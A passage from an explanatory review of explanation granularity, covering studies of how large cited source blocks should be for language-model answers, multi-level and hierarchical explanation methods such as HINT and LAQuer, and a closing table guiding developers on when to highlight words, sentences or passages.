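A sentence can also be too small because its meaning depends on the sentences around it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, using citations in text that language models generate. They divided each source document into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters received the whole document, answered a question and cited blocks as support for each statement. The experiment had 585 questions and produced 60,976 statements.

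Larger blocks could look better simply because they contain more text. The comparison therefore includes only statements that cite a similar total number of sentences. For example, a statement that cites 16 sentences might cite eight blocks of two or one block of 16.

Another language model judged the citations. Precision was the share of cited blocks containing relevant information, and recall was how fully the blocks together supported the statement. The table shows F1 for Llama-3.3-70B when it cited 16 to 31 sentences per statement.

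| Task | Blocks of 2 | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising government reports | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | **0.90** |
| Multi-step questions | 0.32 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Factual questions | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.78 | **0.82** |
| General conversation | 0.13 | **0.49** | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The best block size was 16 sentences for government reports and 4 for multi-step questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best size depends on where the evidence is. Statements about government reports tend to rely on long continuous passages, whereas multi-step questions combine separate facts, and large blocks add irrelevant text around each one. The best size for government reports may be larger than 16, which was the largest size possible in this comparison. A block of 32 would exceed the 31-sentence maximum.

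For all four models and all four ranges of total text length, the block size that gave the best citations was larger than the smallest one available, and in 12 of the 16 combinations it was 4 or 8 sentences. Averaged over each model's statements, switching from single sentences to the best size changed the correctness of the answers by between −2.3% and +4.4%, so better citations came with little loss of accuracy.

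However, the scoring favours larger blocks. Suppose a model cites 16 consecutive sentences and every fourth one is relevant. Precision is 25% if it cites them singly, but 100% if it cites them as four blocks of four, because every block contains a relevant sentence. The reader has the same 16 sentences to check either way.

Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias, since it treats all the cited text as one piece. They also point out that recall fell at the largest block size in 14 of the 16 combinations. This supports their claim that blocks can be too large, but it doesn't prove that the whole improvement over small blocks is real. Some of it probably is, because the two largest models had their highest recall in this range of total text with blocks of eight.

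The experiment does not show which citation size is easiest for people to check. In one comparison with single-sentence citations, the models cited about nine separate sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% of them were relevant. Checking nine scattered sentences may well take longer than reading one paragraph. The researchers had a similar impression when they labelled 200 statements themselves, though they did not measure time or accuracy. With blocks of one or two sentences, they often had to read the surrounding text, and with blocks of 16 or more, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

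These results also don't transfer directly to classification. The models chose their own citations, and a citation is good if the source supports the statement, whether or not the model relied on it. But the study does show that one sentence is often too little evidence and that the right amount varies with the task.

### Showing sentences first and words on request

A display can use more than one unit. The method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* scores sentences first. The reader or an automatic rule then picks a few to split into phrases or words and leaves the rest whole.

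For the invented film review, the first stage scores 20 sentences. The second splits the two highest-scoring sentences into about 40 words and scores them along with the other 18 sentences, for about 58 units. At ten classifier runs per unit, the two stages take 200 and about 580 runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 400 words. In the example above, the first stage would find the sentence about Hallam and the second would show that the name was responsible.

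Rychener and colleagues point out that this two-stage approach requires fewer trial deletions, but that deleting words in the second stage still damages the text. The multi-level method limits this damage by removing only a few units at a time. It can also miss a sentence in the first stage if strong positive and negative words in it cancel out. A reader who finds the highlighted sentence convincing has little reason to ask for the word scores, so the faulty name could easily go unnoticed. Developers testing a classifier should see those scores by default.

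*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, Gui and He, 2022) describes HINT, a classifier with several levels of explanation built in. It marks important words, gives each sentence a topic and a positive or negative score, and groups sentences on similar topics. For one negative review, the display shows that the reviewer disliked the acting and the script but enjoyed the Pink Floyd soundtrack, which a short list of negative words would not make clear. HINT shows all the levels together rather than on request.

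Three people with at least a master's degree in computer science rated explanations for 100 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison included HAN, which marks words and sentences, and VMASK, which marks only words.

| Quality | HAN | VMASK | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader can predict the label | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
| Faithful to the prediction | 3.92 | 4.06 | 4.28 |
| Informative | 3.79 | 3.93 | 4.11 |

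HINT had the highest ratings, but the words-only display was rated higher than HAN on all three qualities. Adding sentences to a display therefore doesn't guarantee a better explanation, although the systems also differ in other ways. The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.37), and they couldn't observe what each classifier used, so their faithfulness ratings measure plausibility. Yan and colleagues cut reviews to 10 sentences and news articles to 18, so they didn't test long documents.

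*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets readers choose which phrases to check in summaries and answers that language models write from source documents. After the reader marks a phrase, the system rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, then looks for the exact passages that support it. For example, it rewrites "They deserve to know what they are eating" as a statement about consumers.

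In a collection where people had marked the supporting text, checking one fact required reading an average of 128 characters when the display showed only the relevant phrases, 279 when it showed whole sentences, and about 4,680 when it showed whole documents. Smaller units save reading when the system picks the right ones.

The short passages LAQuer selects as evidence for a fact often don't support it on their own. For ordinary summaries, LAQuer reduced the text to read from 1,682 content words to 32. An automatic check found that the full sources supported 84.5% of the rewritten facts, but the selected passages supported only 49.7%. A manual check of some examples found a larger drop, from 91.5% to 39.0%. For long answers to questions, the manual check found a drop from 90.9% to 59.5%. The selected passages often omitted the general subject. One mentioned several "issues" but not that they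 concerned the Supreme Court. A full sentence might have included the missing context, though it could also have been in another paragraph.

No readers tried LAQuer. GPT-4o divided the generated text into facts to simulate what people might mark, and the only human check was the researchers' own review of 160 examples. In a larger study of the multi-level method, 88 machine-learning practitioners said which display they preferred, but they were not tested on whether they could use it to find a mistake. It is therefore still unknown whether people ask for word scores when they need them.

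### Choosing a unit

The evidence favours different units under different conditions:

| Unit | Conditions that favour it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A developer is looking for a faulty cue, or the text has only one or two sentences | Actor names tested by Eshuijs and colleagues |
| Linked phrases | The label depends on how two short parts of the input are related | SpanEx, by Ray Choudhury and colleagues |
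| Single sentences | A reader wants to know whether the label fits the text, and each sentence makes sense alone | The "worst villain" example from Rychener and colleagues |
| Passages of about 4 to 16 sentences | The evidence is continuous, or sentences refer back to earlier ones | Citations tested by Wang and colleagues |
| Groups of separate sentences | The document repeats a fact, or several facts are needed together | Repeated facts studied by Yuan and colleagues, and ranked evidence by Alt and colleagues |

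In a conversation, the best passage may be a turn together with the question it answers.

The evidence for words is the most direct, because Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names had misled the classifier. The case for single sentences here rests on one example, and the studies of passages and repeated facts did not involve classification.

A developer who doesn't know which condition applies can test a sample of documents. If one name or number accounts for most of a sentence's score, the display should show that word. If deleting the top sentence barely changes the output, the developer can look for other sentences that make the same point and delete them along with it. If two sentences have a much larger effect together than their separate effects combined, the display should show both. If people can't understand a highlighted sentence without reading the one before it, the highlight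 should include both.
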